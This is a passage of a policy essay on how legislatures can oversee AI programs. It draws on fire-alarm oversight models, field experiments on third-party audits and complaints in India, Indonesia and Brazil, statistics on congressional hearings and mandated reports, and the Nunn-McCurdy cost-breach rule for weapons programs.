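All the fire-alarm models depend on somebody outside the program knowing something is wrong. In ordinary regulation, the law helps outsiders find out. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must announce that it is considering a new rule, take comments and respond to the evidence. McCubbins argues that these steps keep an agency from presenting Congress with a finished policy that already has organized supporters, and that they give affected groups time to call their representatives. But the act's rulemaking procedure exempts military functions and government contracts, and it doesn't apply to a company that updates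 its own model. Outsiders may not notice a fault in a classified system, or in a model that a developer uses only internally.

Lupia and McCubbins also assume that the legislator knows the status quo. Bawn doubted this even for air pollution, where she thought Congress would be surer of what the Sierra Club wanted than of what current policy was doing. The assumption is much more doubtful for AI. A legislator with a nine-month-old report may not know what the office's current model can do. If so, an honest statement that a new policy is "better" helps her less, because she doesn't know what it is better than.

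In the game, whenever a verifier appears, it reveals the truth before the legislator decides. In practice, a verifier needs access and the freedom to report, which METR did not fully have at Anthropic. Auditors may also want to please whoever pays them, a problem economists have studied in field experiments. An audit that takes as long as GAO's review of AI requirements may end well after the decision it was meant to inform.

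A late audit can still do part of the verifier's job. In the worked example, suppose the verifier appears with the same 40% probability but only a year after the decision. The legislator must choose without seeing the proposal, but the informant still expects a penalty of 0.2 for a lie, so she can still rule out proposals between 0.5 and 0.7 when he says "better". This is a reason to combine briefings that can't be checked in time with audits that finish after the decision. The combination works only if the briefing made claims definite enough to test, the agency kept the records and the model version that the briefing described, and the person who made the claims can still be punished.

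Last, the game assumes that the legislator can reject the proposal before it takes effect, but many real alarms follow the event. McCubbins concedes that control after the fact is weak even in ordinary policy. Overturning an agency's decision takes a new statute, so the agency can be safe if it pleases either chamber or the president. Even a new statute can't reverse some acts involving AI, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because anyone may have copied them. Legislators can still punish the developer, and the prospect of punishment may deter others.

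### What a legislature can build

Lupia and McCubbins answer much of this by arguing that legislators can create good informants and verifiers, as Congress did with GAO, rather than assume they already exist. In environmental laws, Congress gave ordinary citizens broad rights to challenge agencies in court, and some agencies set up offices that help people pay for such challenges. Members of Congress also punish misleading lobbyists by refusing to meet with them again.

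A penalty can deter lying without being large or certain, as long as the chance of catching a liar, the chance of punishing one who is caught, and the size of the punishment are all above zero. The paper acknowledges that the chance of catching a liar is the hardest of these to secure. For AI, it depends on access to systems and records. If a legislature raises the fine for a false report but auditors still lack that access, the expected penalty remains small because the chance of catching a liar is close to zero.

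A method that takes less effort is to set informants against one another. If two of them want opposite outcomes and each would like to expose the other, neither can safely lie. Lupia and McCubbins expect this to work best on subjects that matter to many well-informed interests. AI partly fits that description, because developers know enough to dispute a rival's claims about what models can do, and a company that lost a contract has reason to scrutinize the winner. But developers know much less about what happened inside a rival's laboratory, and they have little reason to contradict one another when the whole industry wants the same answer, such as on how much it should have to report.

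McCubbins's work suggests controlling irreversible harms in advance, especially by deciding who must prove what. American law requires a drug company to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The original Toxic Substances Control Act instead put the burden of proof on the Environmental Protection Agency. McCubbins wrote in the late 1990s that the agency had not managed to regulate any of some 50,000 chemicals potentially within its reach, apart from those posing an imminent risk. He also observed that companies brought fewer new drugs to market in the United States than in other countries. A legislature that made AI developers prove safety first would no longer depend on an alarm, but it would have to accept delay and would need someone able to judge the proof.

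These remedies usually require a statute, which faces the same vetoes as any attempt to overrule an agency. They also assume that legislators want to know. McCubbins grants that evidence of a committee's influence is not reassuring if the committee has joined an agency and an industry in serving the industry's interests. He answers, in part, that the budget and appropriations committees can check such a committee.

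The advantage of creating verifiers is that Congress needs to win the vote only once, ideally while it is still setting up the program and officials want its money. McCubbins points out that such procedures rarely change afterward, so they keep protecting the interests of the coalition that wrote them. This durability is a drawback for AI, because a statute that names a particular test or threshold will be as hard to change as one that creates an inspector. Legislators would do better to set in law who may inspect, what records officials must keep and the penalties for false reports, and to let the inspectors choose the tests.

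## What field experiments show about audits and complaints

In the formal models, legislators can trust a report more when someone may check it and lying is punished. Economists have tested parts of that idea by randomly choosing which factories, villages or towns face a check, then comparing them with the rest. Because the choice is random, a large difference between the groups afterward is probably due to the check. The main experiments took place in India, Indonesia and Brazil and dealt with pollution and stolen money. Their reports went to regulators, prosecutors and villagers, so the experiments show whether checking makes people more honest, but not what a national legislature would do with the results.

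### Who hires the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Originally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and send the readings to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while an honest audit cost roughly $800 to carry out at the textile plants that made up most of the market. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

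Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try another arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, put 233 of them into a new scheme for the audits of 2009 and 2010, and left 240 under the old rules. The scheme had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
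- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not when one would happen.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

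Late in the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they would look legal without being suspiciously low.

Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings at the old-rules plants met the limit, against nearly 85% of the auditors' readings. The difference means auditors falsely reported 28.8% of readings as compliant, compared with only 5.4% under the new scheme. These are shares of readings, not of plants, and each plant supplied about seven. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change.

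The plants in the scheme also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average reading was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties mostly for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was small.

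Because the four parts were introduced together, nobody can say how much each contributed. The best evidence on any single part is that reported pollution at the plants in the scheme jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, but that comparison is over time, not randomized. Around 30% of plants filed no audit each year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that these included especially dirty plants under the old rules. They tentatively put the scheme's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, and they warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors. The results persuaded the regulator, and according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, Gujarat changed its rules in January 2015 to assign auditors at random and have someone double-check their work.

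### Audits and complaints on the same roads

The closest thing to a direct comparison of audits and complaints is a field experiment on the Indonesian island of Java. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages that were each about to surface a road as part of a project worth about $9,000 on average. Government auditors normally examined about 4% of such projects. In 283 villages, Olken arranged for officials to be told before construction began that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a village meeting.

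He also tried to bring ordinary villagers into the three meetings at which each building team had to account for its spending. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head, who normally issues the invitations, can fill the room with supporters. In a third of the villages, Olken's staff therefore had 300 or 500 extra invitations sent out before each meeting. In another third, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form. Villagers returned the forms in sealed boxes, and a member of the research team read out a summary at the meeting.

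To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They then asked local suppliers about prices and workers about their wages, and compared the estimated cost of the road with the village's accounts. Since builders always lose some material, Olken had four short test roads built to measure the normal loss.

In villages with the usual small chance of an audit, 27.7% of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. Estimates of the reduction range from about five to nine percentage points depending on the statistical method, and Olken settles on eight. The invitations raised meeting attendance by about 40%, and villagers returned around 140 completed comment forms per meeting, but neither the invitations nor the forms reduced missing spending by more than about three points, a difference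 that could easily be chance.

Villagers were better monitors when their own money was at stake. The invitations cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but did nothing about missing materials, which made up most of the cost. Olken's explanation is that a worker who catches the team pocketing his wages may get them back, while a villager who complains about thin gravel shares the benefit with everyone. The effect of the comment forms depended on who handed them out. When schoolchildren took them home, missing spending fell by five to nine points, though not all the estimates are statistically significant. When neighborhood heads distributed them, missing spending didn't fall, and the comments were more favorable, apparently because the heads had picked people who liked the project.

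The audits worked mainly as a threat. Olken's engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for a visit. Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the spending was unaccounted for. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, usually missing receipts or skipped procedures, but seldom found proof that would stand up in court. Village heads who faced re-election within two years responded most, perhaps because they could lose their jobs over a bad audit. Some officials may also have switched to favoring relatives in hiring, which the auditors did not examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road.

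A later reanalysis of Olken's data complicates the conclusion about audits. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a working paper also titled *Monitoring Corruption*, separated villages that expected an audit from those that did not, and looked at villages where schools had distributed the invitations or forms. The table gives the average share of spending that was missing.

| | Usual 4% chance of an audit | Certain audit |
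|---|---|---|
| No invitations or forms | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations or forms sent through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

Either method alone brought the missing share down to about a fifth, and using both did no better. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that villagers who know an auditor is coming see less point in speaking up. Where no audit was planned, the invitations and forms raised the number of problems discussed at meetings by 16%, but where one was planned they had almost no effect. By the paper's estimate, villagers' participation was almost three times as cost-effective as auditing. Olken did not report these small-subgroup comparisons in 2007, and some of the differences in participation are not statistically significant. The results are a good reason to run the test again, but not enough to conclude that announcing an audit silences complaints.

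Complaints can also fail because they reach people who lack the power to act. *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability* describes an experiment in Uganda that delivered regular, officially certified reports on citizens' findings and told citizens what to expect from local government. Several citizens then complained directly to the officials concerned, who did not ignore them. The researchers had not anticipated this, and they concluded that citizens' reports need to leave the responsible authorities unable to deny that they knew of a problem.

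### Conduct after an audit

The villagers in Olken's study knew that one project would be audited once. Evidence from Brazil covers what happens after the auditors leave. Since 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller has drawn towns in public lotteries, held alongside the national lottery, and audited how they spent federal money. Ten to fifteen auditors spend a week or two in each town, and the comptroller publishes their report online. By February 2015 the comptroller had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so some towns had been drawn more than once.

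*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) could therefore compare towns facing their first audit with towns that had been audited before. Corruption was 8% lower in the towns with a past audit. This proportional fall is much smaller than the one in Indonesia, where the certainty of an audit cut missing spending by about 30%. A past audit also made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20% more likely.

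A past audit does not change a town's odds in the next lottery, but Avis and colleagues think it still deters corruption because mayors don't know how often future lotteries will be held and learn from experience that the risk is real. Evidence from neighboring towns supports this explanation. In places with local media, where a mayor would hear about an audit next door, each additional audited neighbor reduced corruption by 7.5%. Using a model of mayors' choices, the researchers attribute 72% of the total reduction to fear of legal consequences, and much less to voters removing corrupt mayors. That split depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the estimate of the total reduction, 8%, comes directly from the lottery. The researchers also checked whether mayors had merely learned to hide corruption better and found no sign of it.

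The audits did not reduce mismanagement. Fear of prosecution can make a mayor more honest without making his staff more competent. The finding on mismanagement is the least encouraging one for AI, because legislators often worry less about theft than about an office deploying a system it doesn't understand.

Avis and colleagues describe two other studies that help show how much warning to give before an audit. In May 2009 the Brazilian comptroller told 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points and reduced the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%. In Puerto Rico, audit reports published shortly before an election reduced corruption for a while, but the effect had faded by later rounds. Avis and colleagues point out that politicians in Brazil could not anticipate an audit because the lottery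 chose the towns. The evidence supports making the risk of an audit well known and its timing hard to guess, as the back-checks in Gujarat did.

### Whether legislators use what they are given

Even an honest report may not influence legislators, who can be remarkably inattentive. In 1971 a member of the Texas House introduced, as a prank, a resolution honoring Albert DeSalvo, known as the Boston Strangler, and the House passed it unanimously. Zelizer (2018) tells the story in *Legislating while Learning* and argues that the fault usually lies in how legislatures supply their members with information. Surveys suggest that legislators have too much information and do not know what to trust.

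Zelizer worked for a caucus, a group of members organized around a shared interest, in a Southern state legislature that he agreed not to name. He told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that he had met with about 75 legislators. He briefed each of them on a random selection of bills, then looked at which bills they sponsored. On average, a briefing made a legislator more likely to support a bill, which Zelizer attributes to reduced uncertainty. The effect was largest on bills the legislator already leaned toward. Briefings and signals from close colleagues also had a larger effect together than their separate effects would suggest.

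These briefings came from a staff member who had no program to defend. In further experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced members more than a citizen advocate or a professional lobbyist did. This suggests that an audit or complaint will have more effect if a committee's own staff presents it, though none of these experiments tested that.

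Legislators can also respond to evidence of what their voters think. Butler and Nickerson, in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals in the summer of 2008 and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. But in another field experiment, reported in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (2018), Kalla found that most state legislators did not care to learn what the public thought. Both findings can be true, because legislators may act on survey data they are given without ever seeking it out.

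These studies all concern support for bills. Oversight is harder, because a committee member who reads an audit may have to admit that a program she voted for is failing. Zelizer found that briefings work best on bills a legislator already leans toward, which gives some reason to fear that the committee member will discount the bad news, but none of these studies tested how legislators respond to a damaging report.

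### What an AI program could borrow

The most useful lesson from Gujarat is that the body under audit should not choose or pay its auditor. The auditors there were certified, faced penalties and could serve one client only for a limited time, yet they still reported false numbers. A law that requires AI developers to hire a certified auditor would reproduce the system that failed. A regulator could instead assign the auditor and pay from a fund to which all developers contribute. Assigning a new auditor every year would probably be a mistake. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and learning a developer's systems is likely to take at least as long.

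Back-checks could be used in AI audits almost unchanged. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the first team's tests on the same version of the model within a couple of weeks. The developer would have to keep that version available. Otherwise, the two teams' results might differ only because the model had changed.

Legislators could also announce audits when they fund a program, as Olken did before the villages bought any gravel. This causes no delay, because the threat works while the program is still running. A lottery could extend the threat to more programs, but the odds must be high enough to notice. If GAO randomly chose 30 of the roughly 1,200 AI uses that agencies listed in 2023 to audit each year, each use would face a 2.5% risk, lower than the 4% at which Indonesian villages lost more than a quarter of their money. Choosing the 30 from the 120 highest-stakes uses would match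 the 25% odds that had an effect in Brazil.

The Indonesian results support using a complaint channel that the overseen body does not control, like the forms sent home with schoolchildren. If a company's managers choose which employees or customers speak to the committee, they will probably choose satisfied ones. People are also more likely to complain about pay, lost benefits or lost contracts than about a danger spread thinly across everyone, so committees need auditors to find those shared dangers.

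### Where roads and smokestacks differ from AI

These experiments depended on measurements that both sides could accept. The back-checkers in Gujarat sampled the same outlets as the auditors, with the same equipment and procedures, and Olken's engineers could dig up the road. AI tests are less settled, and two competent teams can get different results from the same model by choosing different tasks or giving it different instructions. Paying auditors for agreement with a back-check would then push them toward the most common test, even if that test missed the dangerous behavior.

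The things being audited were also slow to change. An engineer could arrive months after the work was finished and still learn what the village had built, but an AI office may have replaced its model by then. Even in Gujarat, plants knew the auditors' visiting dates and could turn on their pollution controls for the day. A developer could similarly submit a version of a model with stricter safeguards than the one its customers use, so an auditor would need to confirm that the two versions are the same.

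Auditors can check records when they can't measure the thing itself. In Indonesia, villages that scored better on the auditors' paperwork checklist also had less money missing, about 5.5 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in the score. For an AI program, the equivalent records would be test logs, approvals and notes of which model version was running on which date. Gaps alone prove nothing, but they could help an auditor decide where to look more closely.

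Randomized evidence on frontier developers will be hard to get because there are so few of them. Duflo and colleagues could compare hundreds of industrial plants. A legislature that randomly assigned auditors to half a dozen companies would learn almost nothing. Government uses of AI are numerous enough for a randomized trial, and an agency could run one with its existing inventory of AI uses.

Audits would also need real penalties behind them. The year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator cut off the water or power of about one plant in ten, and Brazilian mayors feared prosecution. GAO can only recommend, so an accurate audit of an AI program may change little unless Congress has tied money or a legal duty to the result.

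## What statistics on the US Congress show about hearings and mandated reports

When GAO or an inspector general reports a problem, legislators' most visible response is a hearing. Several researchers have collected data on thousands of hearings to learn when committees hold them and whether agencies change afterward.

### One agency, four problems

In 2000 Americans learned that faulty Firestone tires had caused more than 100 deaths. Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to build, by mid-2002, a system for collecting manufacturers' data on accident claims. *Congress in the Administrative State*, a 2018 article by the legal scholar Brian Feinstein, uses what followed to show why a hearing's effect is hard to measure.

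In January 2002 an inspector general criticized the agency on several counts. The next month a House subcommittee took up two of them at a hearing: an overdue data system and an overdue rule on tire-pressure warnings. The agency finished the first phase of the data system nine months later, but the rule was still incomplete in September 2004, after a court had thrown out the first version. Legislators ignored two other criticisms. The agency fixed one anyway by having its analysts review one another's recall decisions, but its cost overruns continued.

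Arranging peer review among a handful of analysts is much easier than issuing a technical regulation that carmakers may fight, so simply comparing problems that got a hearing with problems that didn't would mix up the effect of hearings with the difficulty of the problems.

### Matching similar problems

Feinstein assembled 14,431 "infractions", meaning published criticisms of federal agencies from 1991 to 2012. Inspectors general supplied 83% of them. The rest came from GAO's lists of agencies' main management challenges and from critical editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Each infraction has one code for the agency and another for one of 42 subjects, such as procurement or excessive leniency toward a regulated industry.

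An infraction counts as having had a hearing if a committee held one on the same agency and subject within 12 months of the first criticism. It counts as recurring if the same agency and subject codes appear in the sources 13 to 24 months after the first criticism. Feinstein then paired each infraction that had a hearing with a similar one that did not. The two came from the same two-year Congress and subject area and were as close as possible on nine other features, including how often the sources had mentioned the problem and how far apart the agency, the committee and the chamber were politically.

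Of the infractions with a hearing, 33.3% recurred, compared with 40.9% of those without, a difference of 7.6 percentage points, or 18.5% in relative terms. About 236 infractions a year had a hearing, so at that difference hearings would have prevented about 18 repeats a year. The article gives 47, which is hard to reconcile with the two recurrence rates.

The comparison is only partial evidence of cause and effect. Committees may prefer problems that an agency is about to fix, or that a powerful group wants fixed, and Feinstein acknowledges having no measure of donors' interests or members' pet causes. The codes are also broad, so a second criticism of the same department's procurement may concern a different contract. A problem can also drop out of the data because the inspector general moved on to something else. For the most politically contested subjects, the estimated reduction was 14.6%,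 with a margin of error that included zero.

One bias, however, makes hearings look less useful than they are. If an agency fixes a problem because it fears a hearing, the study counts that as a success without a hearing. The study is fair evidence that hearings help, but weak evidence of how much they help.

### When committees look, and when they don't

The same data show which problems committees choose. Feinstein estimated legislators' politics from their votes and agencies' politics from their employees' campaign donations. Hearings were more likely when the agency's views were far from the chamber's. They were also 10.6% more likely when the subcommittee chair's views were fairly close to those of the chamber's majority than when they were further away. The explanation is that a committee with unusual views has reason to avoid hearings, which might prompt the full chamber to pass a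 law the committee dislikes. The House subcommittee that held the tire hearing also oversaw the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which consumer groups were criticizing heavily, but held no hearing on the commission that year.

Feinstein recommends giving several committees authority over the same agency, so that one reluctant committee can't shield it. Gailmard's model suggested that committees sharing a task might each leave it to the others. Both can be right, because overlap helps when one committee doesn't want to investigate, but can hurt when they all want an investigation and would rather another committee did it.

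Committees also review past agency actions. In *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, MacDonald and McGrath (2016) counted the days of oversight hearings in each chamber from 1947 to 2010. Earlier research had found more oversight when the president and the chamber's majority belonged to different parties. MacDonald and McGrath found a similar increase just after a chamber's majority party regained the presidency, with about 85 more hearing days a year than under long-established one-party control. The increase was larger the longer the party had been out of the White House. Their model predicts about 450 House hearing days a year after four years out and over 625 after twelve.

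They interpret these hearings as an effort to undo the previous administration's decisions with the help of a friendly new one. They base this on the hearings' timing, since they did not sort the hearings by whether they dealt with old decisions. A second dataset, covering 62 agencies from 1999 to 2011, gives the interpretation some support. During these bursts, committees held more hearings with agencies that shared their politics, which they could expect to cooperate.

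The long-run trend depends on what researchers count. The total number of hearing days rose unevenly over the six decades. But *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy* (MacDonald, 2023), which used transcripts from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, found that the committee's oversight fell substantially from the late 1980s and that it increasingly examined policies instead of what officials were doing. A committee could likewise hold many hearings on AI policy without learning how any particular agency uses AI.

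### Who noticed first

The infractions data loosely fit McCubbins and Schwartz's expectation that legislators wait for alarms. Of the 5,202 oversight hearings in the data, 4,801 followed a published criticism of the same agency on the same subject within the previous year. These figures overstate the link, because inspectors general criticize large departments on many subjects every year. Still, committees seem mostly to choose from problems that others have already described. Those others were usually inspectors general, whom Congress funds to look for problems, so these hearings are better seen as the second half of a patrol than as a response to angry constituents.

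Hearing counts leave out much of what complaints accomplish. A former committee staff director told MacDonald and McGrath about a call from a nurse, who warned that a drug built up to toxic levels in patients with kidney problems. The label did not mention this, and some patients had died. The staffer pressed the Food and Drug Administration, which briefly resisted, then changed the label. The staffer thought the agency gave way partly because it feared the committee's other investigations.

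### Who helps legislators respond

A hearing achieves little if members have nothing to say. In *What Happens After the Alarm?*, Hall and Miler examined a 1997 fight over stricter federal limits on smog and soot. Industry groups complained to Congress, while health and environmental groups defended the limits. Hall and Miler counted the arguments that each of the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee made in letters to the Environmental Protection Agency and at five hearings. They also asked 15 lobbyists how often they had contacted each member's office.

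Lobbyists spent most of their time on members who already agreed with them, and industry lobbyists contacted allies over three times as often as undecided members. They were helping with the members' work more than trying to change minds, by explaining research and drafting questions for hearings. Several said that staff turnover made offices depend on them, and one described "panic calls" from staff who needed questions just before a hearing.

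This help led members to make more arguments. A member friendly to the health groups would make about one argument without any contact from them and almost four after 30 contacts. Industry's allies made about ten more arguments after 80 contacts than after none. Campaign contributions had no measurable effect. Hall and Miler tested whether lobbyists had picked members who were going to speak anyway and found no sign of it. The study covers a single, unusually prominent case, so the numbers may not apply to others.

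Industry made about twice as many contacts as the health groups, so it got more of its allies' time. The same imbalance is likely on AI. Developers employ most of the people who could explain a model's test results to committee staff at short notice. A small group of users or researchers may raise an alarm but have nobody to help a legislator follow it up.

Legislators can get help from staff instead of lobbyists. The former staff director estimated that each hour of a hearing takes perhaps 100 hours of staff work. MacDonald and McGrath calculate that 85 extra days of four-hour hearings would use 34,000 staff hours that could not be spent on legislation. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 increased congressional staff, and earlier scholars attributed part of the long rise in hearings to staff growth.

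### A test with a harder measure

Published criticism is a rough measure of an agency's performance. In *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, Ban and Hill (2025) used a more precise one, the share of an agency's payments that were improper, meaning the agency should not have made them or got the amount wrong. Members of both parties want this share to be lower, so there is little dispute about what counts as success. Improper payments came to $247 billion in fiscal 2022.

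Ban and Hill compared agencies whose officials had testified about improper payments with those whose officials had not, allowing for lasting differences between agencies and for changes that affected all of them in a given year. After a hearing, an agency's improper share of payments fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year, or 0.17 points when they looked at individual programs. For one federal highway program with $697 million in improper payments, they calculate that a 0.2-point reduction would save about $99 million.

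They call these effects small, and the overall record supports that description. The average rate was 4.0% in 2005 and 5.9% in 2021, despite five statutes and scores of hearings. But if the decline of 0.17 points a year continued for five years, it would cut a 5.9% rate by about 14%, not far from the 18.5% in Feinstein's study. The estimates depend on the method. One alternative gave an average reduction of 1.5 points in the years after a hearing, while another showed no substantial effect.

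The reported rate usually rose in the year of the hearing. Ban and Hill think this was probably because officials looked harder and found errors they had previously missed. A committee that checked the next figure would conclude that its hearing had made things worse. Legislators who press an agency to report AI failures can expect the same pattern, and an early rise would not prove that the systems have deteriorated.

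### Reports that the law requires

The improper-payments figures come from reports that Congress requires. A 2002 law required agencies to estimate their improper payments, and they had to start reporting the results to Congress and the White House budget office for fiscal 2004. In 2006 the budget office let low-risk programs check their payments every three years instead of annually. It wasn't until 2010 that Congress required inspectors general to audit agencies' compliance every year.

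Legislators evidently paid attention to these reports, since committees held 80 hearings on payment problems between fiscal 2003 and 2021. They showed much less interest in their individual letters. Ban and Hill found that only 80 of 34,419 contacts between legislators and 11 agencies from 2005 to 2014 concerned payment problems. A required report seems to get more use when a committee takes charge of it than when it goes to members in general.

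Ban and Hill had to search current and archived agency websites for old financial reports. Their series begins in 2000 for the Social Security Administration, but only in 2012 for 12 other agencies. In December 2022 Congress passed the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act, under which agencies send their required reports to the Government Publishing Office for posting on one public website. Agencies can withhold sensitive material. The act makes reports easier to find, which should help outside researchers and journalists most, but it doesn't require anyone in Congress to read them.

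Some information never reaches a legislature. American police forces, for example, often fail to report data on killings by their officers. Cook and Fortunato attribute this partly to legislatures' limited capacity for oversight, and argue that well-funded state legislatures may get more data from police. If so, a legislature that adds a reporting duty without adding staff to enforce it is likely to get incomplete data.

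In December 2023, GAO found that the White House budget office had not written the guidance it was required to give agencies on buying and using AI. As a result, agencies couldn't write the plans that were supposed to follow that guidance. The office issued guidance on the use of AI in March 2024, and a new administration replaced it in April 2025. A committee that waited for the agencies' plans would have had about a year to use them before the guidance changed.

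### Why AI fits these data badly

Every infraction in Feinstein's data is a problem that somebody had already noticed and written about. The data can show how often a committee acts on known problems, but not how many problems went unnoticed. This gap is larger for AI than for procurement. An inspector general can compare an invoice with a contract, but a model's fault may appear only with unusual inputs, and an office may mistake it for human error. Private developers have no inspector general and would barely appear in such a dataset.

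The second difficulty is that the statistics use yearly periods, which are long for AI. A committee has up to a year to hold its hearing, and the study covers recurrences in the following year. At the fastest rate in the 2026 measurements, a capability grows 16-fold in one year and 256-fold in two, and at the slowest it triples in two years. Ban and Hill's figures have a similar lag, because an agency measures one year's improper payments by sampling them in the next, and may have changed its procedures before a committee sees the result.

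Delays this long make "recurrence" hard to interpret. An office might replace a faulty model within weeks, and the fault would disappear without anybody having understood it. Or the replacement might fail in a new way that gets the same subject code, and the data would wrongly show an old problem persisting. Interpretation is even harder for the bursts of hearings after a change of president, because after four or eight years the system they examine will probably be gone.

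If auditors recorded the model version with each finding, researchers could check whether the same fault appeared in the next version and count the weeks between a hearing and a fix.

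## Milestone briefings in weapons, intelligence and Pentagon AI programs

Legislators who want to learn of a change while it is under way can require a milestone briefing, which officials must give when the change occurs. Congress has used such triggers for weapons costs and secret operations for decades, and has recently extended them to military AI. The older cases show how officials behave when crossing a threshold brings them unwelcome attention.

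### Cost growth in weapons programs

In the early 1980s, the costs of several prominent weapons, including the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile, far exceeded estimates. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy responded with a rule requiring the Department of Defense to tell Congress when the unit cost of a major weapon rises past a set percentage. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2016 report *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, Congress did not originally intend the rule as a way to manage programs or allocate money. McCurdy expected the prospect of a bad reaction from Congress, the White House budget office or the public to make senior officials ask whether a program was still worth its price. Senator John Tower, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, compared such reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

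The rule calculates unit cost in two ways, by dividing all spending on development, procurement and construction by the number of units, and by dividing procurement spending alone. The department compares both costs with the original estimate and with the current estimate, which is the latest approved revision. A breach is "significant" when either cost is at least 15% above the current estimate or 30% above the original, and "critical" when it is at least 25% or 50% above them, respectively.

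After a significant breach, the department must notify Congress, explain the increase and name the people responsible for the program. After a critical breach, it must also find the root cause and estimate what the alternatives would cost. A 2009 reform added a presumption that the program will end. To save it, the Secretary of Defense must certify, within 60 days of the formal cost report, that:

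- the program is essential to national security;
- the new cost estimate is reasonable;
- the program has a higher priority than those that will lose money to pay for it;
- its managers can control further cost growth.

A program that survives generally loses its last formal approval and has to win it again before officials sign new contracts.

The Defense Department recorded 37 Nunn-McCurdy cost breaches from 2007 to 2015, 24 of them critical. GAO's 2011 *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* counted 47 programs with at least one breach. Eighteen had breached more than once, so notifying Congress the first time often didn't stop costs from growing.

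Breaches have since become rarer. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives an average of about 5.7 a year over the 13 years from 1997, and 2.4 a year over the ten years from 2012. The threat of public reporting may have helped, but the 2016 report lists other possible causes, including tight budgets, better cost estimates, fewer new programs and the cancellation of troubled ones.

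Certification does not always mean that costs are under control. In January 2024 the Air Force reported a critical breach in its Sentinel intercontinental missile program. The department certified the program that July, with an estimated cost 81% above the earlier figure. In the fact sheet *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objects that the secretary can reinstate a program however large its overrun. POGO wants the secretary to need explicit approval from Congress to continue a program, either after the first critical breach or after some number of them.

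### Late warnings and false alarms

Most cost growth occurs while a weapon is still in development, yet 20 of the 37 breaches came in the production phase. Increases can accumulate for years before the total passes the threshold, and by then Congress may have little opportunity to act. Congress normally receives prompt notice, within 45 days of the end of the quarter, but up to 255 days can pass between a manager's first reasonable suspicion of a critical breach and the secretary's certification. A capability that doubles every three months would grow about sevenfold in that time.

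A threshold can also produce a false alarm. The department cut a planned order of a new small bomb from 24,000 to 12,600 because it expected to need fewer. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the fixed development costs were spread over about half as many bombs. The broader measure of unit cost therefore rose 17%, a significant breach. Congress later relaxed one consequence of a critical breach for programs whose costs rise mainly because of a cut in quantity.

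### How programs stayed under the threshold

Before 2006, the department could avoid a breach by revising its estimate, because the rule compared costs only with the current estimate. Suppose a weapon's unit cost rises by 14% three times, and officials approve a new estimate after each rise. The cost is now 48% above the original estimate, but no single rise reached the 15% threshold. Congress added a comparison with the original estimate in 2006, so the third rise would now cause a significant breach. The department's own policy also forbids revising an estimate to avoid a breach.

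The rule covers only programs expected to cost more than about $3.1 billion in procurement or $525 million in research, in 2020 dollars, and it excludes highly sensitive classified programs. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider some kind of overrun reporting for smaller programs, including those on a faster purchasing track called the middle tier. The rule also leaves out operating and support costs, which POGO wants included.

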